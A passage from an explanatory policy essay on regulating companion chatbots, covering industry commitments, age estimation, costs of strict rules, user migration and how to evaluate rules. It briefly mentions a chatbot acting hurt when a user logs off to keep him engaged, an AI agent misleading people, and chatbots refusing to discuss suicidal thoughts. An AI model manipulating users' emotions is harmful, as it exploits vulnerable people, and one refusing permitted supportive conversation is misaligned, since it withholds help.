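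Companies can act faster than legislatures, and some have made commitments that go beyond the law. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tests for in its most advanced models. The next month, OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to support people who rely on it emotionally while showing that it cares whether they have other sources of support.

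Most of the evidence that these commitments work is about what chatbots write. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model and ran the automated grading, and the test can't measure whether any user became less dependent. GPT-5 also did better than most older models in the independent test with simulated patients, which is some evidence that the improvement was not just an artefact of OpenAI's own test.

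A company can also drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. It can release a model despite its own testers' doubts, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A law that required companies to publish their test results and let outsiders repeat the tests would make warnings harder to ignore.

### Age checks

Any rule for minors depends on knowing users' ages. The UK government plans to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) objects that teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT, and treat it as a confidant rather than a lover. Members of the European Parliament have proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. They also say that age checks must respect privacy and don't excuse companies from making their services safe.

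Companies have started to check ages in different ways. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their accounts and behaviour. If it mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can prove their age with a selfie.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and an age estimator correctly flags 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. One million minors would get the adult version. A third of the users flagged, 4.5 million people, would be adults, who would have to prove their age with a photograph or document or accept a version made for children. Lowering the threshold for flagging users would catch more minors but require more adults to prove their age. Minors can also borrow an adult's account.

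### What protection can cost

Xu and colleagues argue that strict rules can hurt the people they are meant to help. They cite research in which companion chatbots supported isolated people and, in some cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students. A chatbot that refused to discuss such thoughts would remove that help. A colder manner can also hurt people, especially those who are distressed because nobody believes them.

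Rules for listed groups also have drawbacks. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the company applies the strictest rule for any group she belongs to, she will face the most restrictions even though she has the most reasons to seek companionship. She may also resent being classed as fragile.

Detecting distress instead of listing vulnerable groups avoids some of this but reduces users' privacy. The Digital Fairness Act addresses a similar problem cautiously. It would ban some harmful personalised pricing when a trader knows that a customer is vulnerable, but would not require traders to collect extra data to find out. This protects privacy but also gives traders a reason to avoid learning which customers are vulnerable.

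Users may also move to services that no regulator supervises. Xu and colleagues expect some to turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o some users tried to build their own versions. Nobody has measured how many people would move because of a rule. Suppose a rule halves the risk for those who stay, and the risk on unregulated services is three times what it was on the original service. If a share *m* of users moves, the average risk becomes 0.5 × (1 − *m*) + 3 × *m* times the old one, so the rule does more harm than good if more than 20% move. The most attached users are probably the most likely to leave, so the true threshold may be lower.

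This is a reason to change how a chatbot behaves before banning people from using it. A companion chatbot would probably lose fewer users if it stopped acting hurt when the engineer logs off than if it refused to talk to him about his divorce.

### What users can do for themselves

Users can partly protect themselves with simple habits, such as calling a relative back on their usual number, trying a problem before asking for a hint, or taking a break from AI.

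The case for AI literacy training is weaker than its popularity suggests. Technical expertise didn't help people notice that an AI agent was misleading them, and brief practice didn't help listeners identify fake voices. But payment and immediate feedback helped people reject wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Training might therefore work better if people practised on realistic errors and learned at once whether they were right, instead of being taught how language models work.

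To find out, researchers could randomly assign schools or workplaces to one of three groups: practice with feedback, an ordinary lesson about AI, or no training. Six months later, they would test whether people rejected bad advice and still accepted good advice. Even effective training would do little for the engineer, who may already understand how his chatbot keeps him talking.

### How to tell whether a rule reduced harm

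Counting what companies do won't show whether people are safer. From July 2027, companion chatbot operators in California must report how many times they referred users to crisis services. If a company's count rises from 10,000 one year to 15,000 the next, more of its users may be suicidal, it may have become better at detecting those who are, or it may be sending more people a hotline number they don't need.

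Researchers should measure harm among everyone a rule covers, including people who leave the regulated service. To test a rule for minors, they can compare people who have just turned 18 with people who are about to, since the two groups are much alike. If a rule cut serious harm from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Other things change around 18 too, such as leaving school, so researchers should make the same comparison in a place without the rule.

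Rules for adults are harder to evaluate, but legislators could phase them in. A regulator might require companies to give a randomly chosen half of their users the safer design six months before the rest, then survey both halves about their sleep, friendships and attempts to cut down their use. Comparing people like the engineer with those on the usual lists of vulnerable people would show whether narrower rules could provide most of the benefit with less burden. A separate trial would have to test whether protected practice preserves skills, because a safer companion chatbot won't maintain a nurse's ability to check for errors.
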